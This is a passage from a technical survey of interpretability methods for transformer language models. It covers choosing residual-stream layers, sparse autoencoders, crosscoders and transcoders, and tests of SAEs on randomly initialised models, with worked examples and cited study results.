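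Features of the current token persist as others appear. Gao and colleagues found two loosely separated subspaces in the stream. About a quarter of the latents lay mostly in a subspace that used a quarter of the dimensions, and each of these latents was active on relatively few different tokens. The other latents could respond to a much wider range. We would expect this if part of the stream still carried the token's identity, although Gao and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

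### Layers that researchers have chosen

Templeton and colleagues read the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet halfway through the model. The usual argument for reading there is that the stream should hold the most abstract features in the middle layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) infers this from the kinds of features that attention heads and MLPs in those layers work with. It also cites a study in which changing the stream in middle layers was more effective at flipping the sentiment of the output.

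Gao and colleagues read later layers, five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small. They describe layer 8 as three quarters of the way through, which fits if they count layers from zero. They wanted a layer near the end, where the stream should contain many features, but not so near that it specialises in predicting the next token. In early experiments, SAEs trained on the last layer of GPT-2 small were qualitatively worse than those trained on layer 8.

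Their appendix shows that a researcher can't choose the layer by a single score. The share of variance the SAE left unexplained was lowest in the early layers, rose with depth and fell again in the last two. But replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction damaged the model's predictions more at each successive layer, including the last two. A researcher who chose the layer with the best reconstruction would pick an early one, full of features that describe single tokens.

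Most recent choices lie between the middle and about three quarters of the depth:

- *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) reads the stream after layer 15 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses what it calls a representative middle layer of the same model.
- Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use an existing SAE for layer 19 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. They say that middle-to-late layers provide the most informative features, but recommend choosing the layer on held-out data.
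- *Steering LLMs?* (2026) mainly uses layer 32 of the 42 in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers chose it early on because it lies in the second half of the model, where they expected steering to work reasonably well.

These reasons are mostly expectations, and the available dictionaries also limit the choice. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) instead compared layers directly by training a steering method at each. Layer 12 worked best, and a linear probe for preferred answers was also most accurate there.

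The exact layer may matter little for reading a property. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested probes across the layers of three models for three concepts, including truthfulness and sentiment. It measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. AUROC varied little from three eighths of the depth upward, and at the study's chosen layer it was never more than 0.006 below its value at the best layer.

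The choice of layer matters more for changing the model's output. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which write text by refining it over several steps. In one of them, a probe was most accurate at layer 8, but steering was strongest at layers 5 to 7. In a second model with the same architecture but a different training loss, steering at layers 8 to 10 shifted the output by up to 91 percentage points, compared with 39 at layers 5 to 7. The best layer for steering therefore depends partly on how the model was trained.

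### One dictionary for all layers

Training a separate dictionary for each layer makes it hard to tell whether a feature at layer 12 is the same as one at layer 8. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided this by training one SAE on vectors taken from the stream after every layer. Each vector is a separate training example, so a token in a model with 12 layers supplies 12 examples. Since the stream carries information forward, they expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on.

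Lawson and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their SAE kept the 32 largest latents for each vector. They standardised the vectors and divided the reconstruction error by the variance, so that the longer vectors of late layers would not dominate training. The SAE performed about as well at each layer as an SAE trained on that layer alone, so a poor dictionary is unlikely to explain the results.

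To measure how far a latent spreads over the layers, they calculate what share of its activation on a token falls at each layer:

share at layer ℓ = activation at layer ℓ / sum of its activations at all layers

They treat these shares as a probability distribution over layer numbers and compute its variance. If a latent is active at only one layer for a given token, its variance for that token is zero. They also pool the distributions over all tokens and compute a second variance, which also includes differences between tokens.

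Suppose a latent in a 12-layer model behaves as expected. It switches on at layer 3 on one token and at layer 7 on another, and both times stays equally active up to layer 12. The variance of the layers where it is active is 8.25 for the first token and 2.92 for the second, with an average of 5.58. The pooled variance is 6.58, because the average layer also differs between the tokens. The average single-token variance is therefore 85 percent of the pooled variance. If the latent were active only at layer 3 on the first token and only at layer 7 on the second, this percentage would be zero.

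Lawson and colleagues found 1 to 10 percent, meaning that on a single token, latents were mostly active at one layer or a few layers close together. Pooled over 10 million tokens, however, the average latent's variance was 54 to 88 percent of the variance over all latents together. Most latents were therefore active at many layers, but at different ones for different tokens, so the dictionary had not divided into one set of latents per layer. The results were similar for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, although the SAEs reconstructed the last two models' activations less accurately.

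### Why a feature can switch off while its content stays

These results are compatible with the claim that the stream preserves information, because a latent responds to a particular direction and a layer can move information from one direction to another. For example, if the stream represents a property with strength 3 along d₁ and a layer adds −3d₁ + 3d₂, the latent for d₁ switches off and one for d₂ switches on. The property is as strong as before, and a probe trained on the layer's output can read it just as well.

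Lawson and colleagues tested for changes of direction between layers by applying a tuned lens to each vector before the SAE, which should bring the directions at every layer closer to those of the last layer. If changes of direction were the main cause, latents should then stay active across many more layers. On single tokens they spread over only modestly more layers, and the pooled share fell to between 37 and 41 percent. This suggests that changes of direction explain at most part of the effect. But the test is not conclusive, because a tuned lens may not align directions that do not affect the model's prediction.

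A latent can also switch off even though its direction has not changed. The residual stream vectors grew longer with depth in these models too, so a feature that stayed the same size made up a smaller share of the vector, and standardising the vectors does not undo this. Since the SAE keeps only the 32 strongest latents per vector, a feature that ranks 30th at layer 5 drops out once later layers write three stronger ones. Consistent with this, latents were active at more layers when Lawson and colleagues allowed more latents per vector, up to a point. The number of active layers was pooled over many tokens, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

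A third possibility is that later layers rewrite features into more specific ones. In GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues found a feature at layer 2 for the word "evidence" in legal, economic and scientific texts. A related feature at layer 4 responded mainly to evidence in court. This later feature still encoded the word, but it also encoded the context.

Estimates of how often features change between layers depend on the matching method. Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed on if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of a feature in the next layer. By this standard, more than half of the features disappeared at each layer, and 80 percent did in later layers. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in the late layers of Gemma 2 2B. They matched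 each feature to the one with the most similar direction in the previous layer, and checked whether both were active on the same token. After layer 18, most features came from the layer before and few were new. The two studies used different models, but also different standards, and a feature can have a recognisable predecessor without a correlation of 0.95.

Matching features by direction can also miss cases where one feature strongly affects another. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in Pythia-160M where removing a feature from the output of the layer 8 MLP strongly changed a feature in the residual stream after that MLP. In 88 percent of these cases, the changed feature pointed in a clearly different direction from both the MLP feature and the earlier stream feature that had been active alongside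 it. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 54 percent.

Balcells and colleagues also tested whether features that disappeared were still in the stream but missing from the next SAE's dictionary. They projected that SAE's reconstruction error onto the old feature's direction and found no sign of the feature. They suggest that such features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they have split or merged. But the error contains only what the next SAE failed to reconstruct. If several new latents rebuild the old direction, the error will be small even though the content is still there.

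Two probes can distinguish the possibilities more directly. The first is trained at a layer where the latent is active, then applied unchanged at a later layer where the latent is off. The second is trained at that later layer.

| Earlier probe at the later layer | New probe at the later layer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The direction still carries the property, and the SAE has dropped it |
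| Fails | Works | The property has moved to other directions |
| Fails | Fails | The property is lost, or no longer linearly decodable |

A crosscoder can follow a feature whose direction changes. This relative of the SAE reads the same token's stream at several layers together and describes all of them with one set of latents. In the notation of *fmxcoders* (2026), slightly simplified, it computes

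z = S(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ z + b_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, and S is a function such as TopK that keeps only a few latents. Each layer has its own encoder E_ℓ and decoder D_ℓ, so a latent can represent d₁ at layer 8 and d₂ at layer 12. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this removes duplicate features, which make computations harder to trace. But a latent has only one activation per token for all layers, so it cannot show at which layer the feature appeared on that token. Lawson and colleagues first tried a similar design and abandoned it for this reason.

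### A procedure for choosing a layer

The layer should be one where the property is both readable and in use. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) observes that probing every layer is cheap, while intervening at every layer is expensive. It therefore makes sense to start with probes:

1. Record the stream at every second to fourth layer, on texts with and without the target property.
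2. Train a probe at each of these layers and measure it on new texts. Keep every layer whose score is close to the best, because small differences may be noise.
3. At the layers that remain, and at a few below them, remove or strengthen the property and measure the change in the model's output. Compare this with an equally large change along random directions. Scale the change to the length of the vectors at each layer.
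4. Repeat the first three steps at the layers in between, and choose the earliest layer at which both tests succeed.

Invented results for a 24-layer model illustrate this. The last column shows how much more often removing the property changes the output than removing random directions does.

| Layer | AUROC of the probe | Extra change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0 points |
| 8 | 0.93 | 2 points |
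| 12 | 0.96 | 31 points |
| 16 | 0.96 | 27 points |
| 20 | 0.95 | 4 points |

A probe can read the property at layer 8, but removing it there changes little, perhaps because later layers compute it again from other content. At layer 20 a probe can still read it, but the remaining layers hardly use it. Of the layers tested, layer 12 is the first where a probe can read the property and removing it has a substantial effect, so layers 9 to 11 would be the next to check.

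At the earliest suitable layer, the stream contains fewer unrelated updates than at later layers, fewer layers could have computed the property, and more layers remain that can respond to an intervention. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) follows part of this procedure. It probes all 32 layers of its model and selects the earliest one with the highest AUROC, using only training data so that the choice cannot bias the final test. It selects the layers for steering separately.

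If removing the property has no effect at the layer where the probe works best, other layers are still worth testing, since steering worked better below that point in one of the diffusion models. It may also help to remove several directions, since the model may store the property in more than one. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* recommends this, but reports that it did not help in one model, BAGEL. Removing 16 directions there affected the target property no more than the controls, which suggests that the model stores the property in directions that other tasks also depend on.

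## How to separate what a layer adds from what it inherits

A researcher who has chosen a layer still has to work out which of its features are new. The layer's update alone is not enough to identify them, because it may only strengthen or delete an existing feature, or move it to another direction. Several methods therefore try other ways to separate old content from new. The simplest adds a table of stored vectors to an ordinary SAE, and the most drastic replaces the SAE with a sparse model of the MLPs.

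### A stored vector for each token

Many latents in a residual-stream SAE do little more than reproduce the current token. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the latents in a set of public SAEs for GPT-2 small reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 percent reconstruct common pairs of tokens. They attribute this to the training data, where common tokens and short phrases occur far more often than any particular long-range context, so an SAE reduces its average error most by memorising them.

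They propose storing one vector T(t) for each token t in the vocabulary and adding it to the reconstruction:

x̂ = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + T(t)

The target is still the full stream x, but the latents only have to account for what the stored vector leaves out. The encoder does not change, so a latent can still respond to the current token, although this does little to improve the reconstruction.

Dooms and Wilhelm start each token's stored vector at the activation the model computes for a text containing only the start marker and that token, and training then adjusts it. This is a reasonable starting point because the stream often stays close to this context-free vector even when there is context. They compared the stream at the end of many prompts with the context-free vectors of all tokens. At every layer of the models they tested, the closest vector belonged to the prompt's last token, or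 to a nearly identical token, more than 20 percent of the time.

At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25 percent fewer active latents. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each of several SAEs, without knowing which SAE each feature came from, on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep semantics. For TopK SAEs, the average rating was 1.7 without the table and 3.0 with it. The sample is small, and they call the result preliminary.

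They also tested Pythia-1.4B, using SAEs trained on only 70 million tokens. Replacing the stream with the reconstruction raised the model's loss by the following percentages:

| Layer | TopK SAE | TopK SAE with token table |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 12.1 |

The table gives training a head start, so part of this advantage might disappear with longer training. However, Dooms and Wilhelm saw no sign of the ordinary SAEs catching up.

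The table adds 3 to 5 percent to training time and roughly doubles the memory needed. An SAE with 24,576 features for GPT-2 small has about 38 million weights, and a table of 50,257 vectors has almost 39 million.

The table removes content that depends on the token alone, which is different from inherited content. In the earlier "Paris" example, attention wrote "French text" in block 3 and the MLP wrote "capital city" in block 8. If that MLP produces "capital city" from the token alone, the context-free vector after block 8 already includes it, so the table removes it along with the token's identity. The dictionary is left with "French text", which was written five blocks earlier. The method is useful for finding features of the context, but it does not show what block 8 contributed.

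### Subtracting what an earlier layer predicts

To remove inherited context as well, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, use an earlier layer as the baseline. Let x be the stream at the earlier layer and y the stream at the later one, for the same token. They fit an affine map from x to y and train the later layer's SAE on the part that the map fails to predict:

r = y − (A x + c)

A is a square matrix and c a vector. They fit both by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, on 500,000 tokens. To reconstruct the later stream, they apply the map to the reconstruction of the earlier one and add the SAE's output:

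ŷ = A x̂ + c + r̂

With more than two layers, each reconstruction builds on the one before.

If A is the identity matrix and c is zero, r is the sum of the updates between the two layers. A fitted map can also remove the parts of those updates that are predictable from the earlier layer. For example, if a layer moves a property from one direction to another, the update contains the whole move, but an affine map can predict it and leave none of it in r. Poduval and colleagues found that such maps explained a large share of the variance at later layers in both Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma, the share fell as the distance between the layers increased.

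An affine map also removes new content that happens to be linear in the old. Suppose the earlier stream is (u, 0), where u is equally often 0, 1 or 2. The next layer leaves the first coordinate alone and writes something into the second. The affine map then predicts the first coordinate perfectly, so only the second matters:

| What the layer writes | Values for u = 0, 1, 2 | What the affine map leaves |
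|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 at random, from another position | Unrelated to u | −1 or 1 |
| 2u | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| max(0, u − 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 1/6, −1/3, 1/6 |

The method works well when the new content is unrelated to the old. The dictionary then describes only what attention added, minus its average. But when the layer writes 2u, the method removes all of the new content.

When the layer writes max(0, u − 1), the map predicts 75 percent of the variance in the second coordinate. An SAE could reproduce the remainder with a constant of 1/6 and a single latent that subtracts 1/2 when u is 1. This is misleading because that latent would be active only on tokens where the layer wrote nothing. So it makes sense to check a residualised feature against the actual update before saying that the layer wrote it.

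Poduval and colleagues tested the method on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, with 65,536 latents per layer and an average of k = 40 to 320 of them active. The residualised SAEs explained less of the variance in the original stream than ordinary SAEs did (0.780–0.864 compared with 0.823–0.902). But when they replaced all four layers with reconstructions computed from clean activations, the model predicted text better with the residualised SAEs than with the ordinary ones at every value of k. At k = 320, the loss with the residualised SAEs was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model.

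Part of this advantage may come from using more active latents. Everything above layer 18 depends on the earlier layers only through the stream at layer 18, so when an ordinary SAE reconstructs that stream from clean activations, the replacements at layers 0, 6 and 12 no longer affect the output. The score then depends on one dictionary with about 320 active latents, whereas the residualised reconstruction uses all four dictionaries, with about 1,280 active latents in total. Comparing residualised SAEs at k = 80 each with an ordinary one at k = 320 would be fairer.

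A more demanding test replaces the layers one after another in a single run, so each SAE receives a stream already altered by earlier replacements. The residualised method first subtracts what it predicts from the previous reconstruction, which should remove part of this disturbance. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs were better when few latents were active, and residualised SAEs were better at k = 160 and 320. In Gemma 2 9B, at k = 160, residualised SAEs raised the loss by 0.743 to 1.093 and ordinary SAEs by 1.591 to 2.371, depending on layer spacing. If these losses are in nats, as is usual, even the smallest increase, 0.743, roughly halves the typical probability of the correct next token.

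Probes for properties were usually more accurate on residualised features than on ordinary SAE features. On Pythia, with k = 40, probes using the best five latents reached 87.9 percent accuracy with residualised features and 84.9 percent with ordinary SAEs. Ordinary SAEs did better on a test that deletes the latents for an irrelevant attribute to stop a classifier from relying on it, scoring higher in all eight settings that Poduval and colleagues report for Pythia. Deleting residualised features could also remove information that the classifier needed.

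The maps add little overhead for a few layers. For Pythia-1.4B, each map has about 4 million weights, while an SAE with 65,536 latents has about 268 million.

### One latent for several layers

Residualised SAEs remove what persists from the later dictionaries. A crosscoder keeps it but counts it once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method in what they describe as a preliminary research note. Training minimises the average error over the L layers that the crosscoder reads, where z is its single set of latents and D_ℓ is the decoder for layer ℓ:

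(1/L) Σ_ℓ ‖x_ℓ − D_ℓ z − b_ℓ‖²

If a feature persists through eight layers, eight separate SAEs each need a latent for it, while a crosscoder can use one latent with eight decoder directions. Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAE also shares one dictionary across layers, but encodes each layer separately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sharing latents across layers helps with tracing computations because it lets features "jump" across layers that leave them unchanged.

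However, a fixed number of active latents favours features that persist across layers. Suppose an old feature accounts for a squared length of 0.01 at each of eight layers, and a new one for 0.01 at the last layer only. Each takes one latent to reconstruct, but reconstructing the old feature lowers the summed error by 0.08, compared with 0.01 for the new one. A crosscoder can therefore miss the features that first appear at its last layer.

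A crosscoder has as many weights as a separate SAE of the same width for every layer it covers. *fmxcoders* questions whether the latents make use of them. The researchers trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models. To see how many layers a latent depends on, they set the input from one layer to zero and recorded the relative change S_ℓ in the latent's activation. They then computed

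coherence = (sum of all S_ℓ) / (largest S_ℓ)

To calculate a latent's coherence, each of the eight layers is removed in turn, and the sum of the resulting changes in the latent's activation is divided by the largest change. The coherence is 1 if only one layer matters and 8 if all eight matter equally. If removing one layer changes the activation by 80 percent, and removing any of the other seven changes it by 10 percent, the coherence is 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9. In crosscoders for Pythia-410M, the average was about 2. Researchers had previously calculated the same ratio from the lengths of the decoder directions, which gave a value above 7. The latents therefore wrote to nearly all layers, but their activations depended mostly on one or two.

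One reading is enough to reconstruct a feature at every layer if the feature persists unchanged, so reading from one layer could be harmless. But crosscoder latents were also worse than those of separate SAEs for classifying texts in three of the four models. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 47 to 51, compared with about 65 for the SAEs. In the fourth model, GPT-2 small, the crosscoder did slightly better. Reconstruction was worse in all four models, although reconstructing eight layers with 64 active latents is harder than reconstructing one layer with 64.

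The study proposes building the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared factors and, during training, hiding each layer's input at random 5 percent of the time. Together, these changes doubled coherence in Pythia-410M and raised F1 to between 68 and 74. Shared factors alone raised F1 further, to between 74 and 82, but left coherence at about 2. The improvement in classification therefore does not come from latents that depend on more layers.

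An ordinary crosscoder also cannot show where a feature began, because it reads all its layers at once. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this type "acausal" and distinguishes it from causal crosscoders, which predict later layers from earlier ones. McDougall and colleagues trained what they call a "weakly causal" crosscoder for Gemma 3, using four layers between 25 and 85 percent of the model's depth. Each latent reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and the later ones.

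If a latent reads the second of the four layers, its feature probably appeared between the first and the second. But training does not guarantee that a latent reads the earliest layer where its feature is present, so it is still useful to probe the first layer for that feature.

### Modelling the MLP's step

None of the dictionaries described so far models how a layer turns old content into new. A transcoder does this for an MLP, by predicting the MLP output m from the normalised stream x:

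f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a function such as TopK or JumpReLU, and training minimises ‖m − m̂‖². A transcoder has as many weights as a residual-stream SAE with the same number of latents, but a researcher has to record two vectors per token instead of one.

The encoder can use anything in the stream, while the decoder only has to reproduce what the MLP adds. Each latent pairs a condition on the stream with the vector the MLP writes when that condition holds. In the "Paris" example, a latent in the transcoder for block 8 could read the token's identity and write "capital city" without having to reproduce the token's identity or "French text".

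An MLP can also rewrite content that it has just read, and an ordinary transcoder needs latents for this too. A skip transcoder handles the linear part separately:

m̂ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

McDougall and colleagues trained both types for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. The skip term added one square matrix per layer and improved reconstruction at a given number of active latents. They argue that it captures content carried through linearly, such as by a rotation, so that the latents can represent what is new or nonlinear. The risk, as with the affine map of Poduval and colleagues, is that if an MLP computes a new property as a linear function of an old one, W_skip may absorb it and no latent will represent it.

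### How the stream links transcoder latents

Because the residual stream is a sum, one can calculate how much each earlier component contributes to a transcoder latent. Suppose latent i in block 5 has activation fᵢ and writes along dᵢ, and latent j in block 9 reads with the encoder vector eⱼ. If normalisation divides the stream by s, the direct contribution of i to the input of j at the same position is

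fᵢ (eⱼ · dᵢ) / s

With fᵢ = 3, eⱼ · dᵢ = 0.5 and s = 5, the contribution is 0.3. The same calculation gives the contributions of the embedding, the attention layers and every other earlier latent. If the embedding contributes 0.9 and latent i contributes 0.3, latent j depends mostly on the token's identity. The skip connection carries these contributions past the layers in between, so the calculation does not need a feature for each layer that passes the content along.

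McDougall and colleagues note that direct connections between transcoder latents become linear if one holds the attention patterns fixed, so one can also trace contributions from other positions. The resulting attribution graph maps which latents contributed to a prediction and by how much. It shows what an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

### Transcoders that write to several layers

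When several MLPs write the same feature one after another, single-layer transcoders represent it with a different latent in each block. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use one latent for all of them. In the notation of *CLT-Forge* (2026), slightly adapted, it reconstructs the MLP output at layer k from latents at that layer and all earlier ones:

m̂_k = W^{1→k} f₁ + W^{2→k} f₂ + … + W^{k→k} f_k + b_k

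Each set of latents f_ℓ still reads the stream at its own layer. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), this design makes it possible to distinguish new features from those carried forward and produces a less redundant graph.

McDougall and colleagues report that the number of weights in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers, as does the computation if done naively. A model with 26 layers needs 351 decoders for a CLT, compared with 26 for single-layer transcoders. They used software that exploits sparsity to reduce the computation, spread the decoders across many devices, and started from trained single-layer transcoders. Even so, they trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

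In tests, cross-layer transcoders gave graphs with fewer latents and fewer connections than single-layer transcoders did. The plot shows only one prompt, but the pattern reportedly held generally and agreed with earlier results from Anthropic. Skip connections made both types of graph more compact.

The evidence that CLTs also imitate a model better is weaker. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared the two types in an image model. They affected image classification to a similar degree when they replaced the MLPs. Both worked well in the last layers and poorly when they replaced every MLP at every position. The study continued with CLTs because only they explicitly show contributions from one layer to another.

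A more compact graph may also misdescribe the computation. Suppose the MLP in block 5 writes feature A, and the MLP in block 9 reads A and writes feature B. A CLT can reproduce both outputs with one latent in block 5 that writes A there and B in block 9. The graph then shows B as a delayed effect of block 5, although block 9 computed it. Deleting A from the stream at block 7 would reveal the error, because the CLT would still write B after the model had stopped.

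### Latents that copy neurons

Even a single-layer transcoder may not describe how its MLP computes. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the latents of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons of the MLPs they imitate. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder points in nearly the same direction as one neuron's input weights and its decoder in nearly the same direction as that neuron's output weights. Neuron features were a minority of each dictionary, but in late layers they accounted for roughly half or more of all latent activations. They were much less common in early layers.

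Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested whether the other latents correspond to anything in the MLP. They compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which are matrices that describe how a small change in the input changes each output. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The similarity was the same with only the neuron features, but fell to about 0.05 with only the remaining latents.

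They also trained transcoders twice from different random starting weights and counted the latents that appeared in both runs. In dictionaries with about a million latents, only 22,000 recurred. In most of the dictionaries, the majority of recurring latents were neuron features, but at the largest size slightly fewer than half were, so some structure beyond single neurons also recurs.

One experiment kept only the strongest neuron activations on each token and trained one linear map to correct the resulting MLP output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than a transcoder did, although it explained less of the variance in the original MLP output. Transcoders therefore seem to use some latents for variation that hardly affects predictions.

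Transcoder latents represented specific phrases much better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers selected the latent and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then looked at the text that most strongly activated each one. The text for the latents contained the phrase 75.6 percent of the time, while the text for the neurons almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such phrases as separate features.

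Their evidence on CLTs is more limited. In two public CLTs, the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections do not match the model's own computation. Resembling a neuron is an imperfect test, though, because a real feature that several neurons produce together would fail it.

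### Circuits built only from the residual stream

A circuit is a set of features and connections that explains how a model produces some behaviour. Some researchers build circuits from residual stream SAEs alone, usually at a few widely spaced layers, and estimate how strongly each feature affects features at the next chosen layer. Others object that skipping layers leaves out the computation a circuit should explain.

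Using only the stream can be justified because it is a bottleneck, so a complete dictionary for the stream at one layer would contain every feature that later layers use. Training dictionaries for the stream at five layers of a large model also takes much less compute than training them for every attention layer and MLP.

The objection is clearest for a circuit with an SAE at the final layer only. A perfect SAE there would reproduce the model's behaviour, yet reveal almost nothing about how the model computed the final features. Placing SAEs every few layers reduces this problem, but they will still miss any feature that one layer writes and a later layer uses and deletes before the next SAE. Defenders of the approach accept that it may miss how and when the model computes something. They think it is still worth finding the important states and how they change with depth.

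In the earlier example, an MLP computes ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(−p − q) to tell whether two properties are equal. SAEs before and after the MLP can find p, q and the new feature "equal". Setting p to zero measures the connection from p to "equal". If both properties are 1, this lowers "equal" from 2 to 1, but if p is 1 and q is −1, it raises "equal" from 0 to 1. The connection changes sign from one text to another, and neither measurement reveals the rule. A transcoder could learn one latent for "both are 1" and another for "both are −1", which together give the rule.

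Reconstruction errors are a practical problem for circuits that rely on the stream. When Poduval and colleagues replaced four to seven layers of Gemma 2 9B with ordinary SAE reconstructions, the loss rose by at least 1.59. A circuit built from those reconstructions describes a badly damaged model unless the researcher also keeps the part of the stream that the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Transcoders leave the skip connection intact, so their errors do not damage inherited content directly. But the results of Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that many transcoder latents don't correspond to steps that the MLP performs.

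SAEs at a few layers of the stream may still be enough to find which information a prediction depends on and roughly where it appears. Transcoders can suggest how an MLP computed a feature, but that explanation is also a hypothesis, which we can test against the MLP's own neurons.

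## How to check that the features describe the model and not just its input

Text has a sparse structure. A passage uses only a few of the tokens in the vocabulary and covers only a few of the topics people write about. The residual stream carries the input forward, so it carries this structure too, and an SAE can find it whether or not the model uses it. A dictionary may therefore contain many sensible features that the model neither computed nor uses.

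### SAEs on transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on transformers that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and read the residual stream at several layers of each. Their TopK SAEs kept 32 latents per token and had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. They compared five versions of each model:

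| Version | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting weights | Pythia's own starting weights |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, in the same way |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, in the same way | Trained |
| Control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

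Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE. For each one, they gave a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) texts that activated the latent and had it write a description. They then gave the same model texts with some tokens marked, and had it use the description to predict whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. The score is an AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random models, and often far lower for the control. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random was narrower in larger models. The gap in the smallest models fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from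 a random one.

The size of the dictionaries might explain part of this trend, because a latent that covers only one token is easy to describe, and a larger dictionary has room for more of them. The SAEs had 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream. Pythia-70M's stream has 512 dimensions, so its SAEs had 32,768 latents, fewer than one for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Pythia-6.9B's stream has 4,096 dimensions, so its SAEs had 262,144 latents, about five per token.

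### Where the structure comes from

The control suggests that the SAEs score highly only when each token has the same vector every time it occurs. The vectors don't have to be trained, since random embeddings also gave high scores in the larger models. Skip connections work without training, so they would carry each token's vector to the later layers even in a random model.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers might also preserve the sparse structure of their input, or even amplify it. Preservation is easy to show for a layer that only multiplies by a random matrix W. Let the input be x = Dz, where z holds the strengths of many features, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. The layer's output is

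Wx = (WD)z

This is a sum of the same features with the same strengths, but along new directions, so an SAE may still be able to find them.

To test for amplification, Heap and colleagues made artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They passed this data, and Gaussian noise for comparison, through a random two-layer MLP. Before the MLP, SAEs needed much less activation to describe the structured data than to describe the noise equally well. After the MLP, the difference was small. This suggests that a random MLP's output looks fairly sparse whatever its input. They leave open which mechanism matters more in transformers.

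### What did differ between trained and random models

The latents of the random models mostly responded to single tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a latent's activation over tokens,

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that is equally active on four tokens has an entropy of log 4.

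In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the random models it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. For example, a latent at layer 24 of one random version of Pythia-6.9B responded to the word "tasks". A latent at layer 20 of the trained model responded to parts of many different surnames, such as "Dunham" and "Jolie", and its description scored 0.90. The control's latents also had high entropy, but their descriptions were hardly better than guessing, so high entropy alone is not a good sign. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

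Heap and colleagues claim only that the average description score can't show whether SAEs find more in a trained model than in a random one. In Pythia-1B, the score didn't even reveal the weakness of a very small dictionary, only twice as wide as the stream and with four active latents per token, although explained variance and recovered loss were clearly worse. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that averaging over randomly chosen latents gives little weight to a few latents that are active very often and hard to interpret. They therefore also tried weighting each latent by how often it is active.

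The result may not hold for other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models on one collection of web text. They cite an experiment with chess games in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They say this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the data, whereas sparse structure in language tends to correspond to meaning.

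### SAEs with random parts

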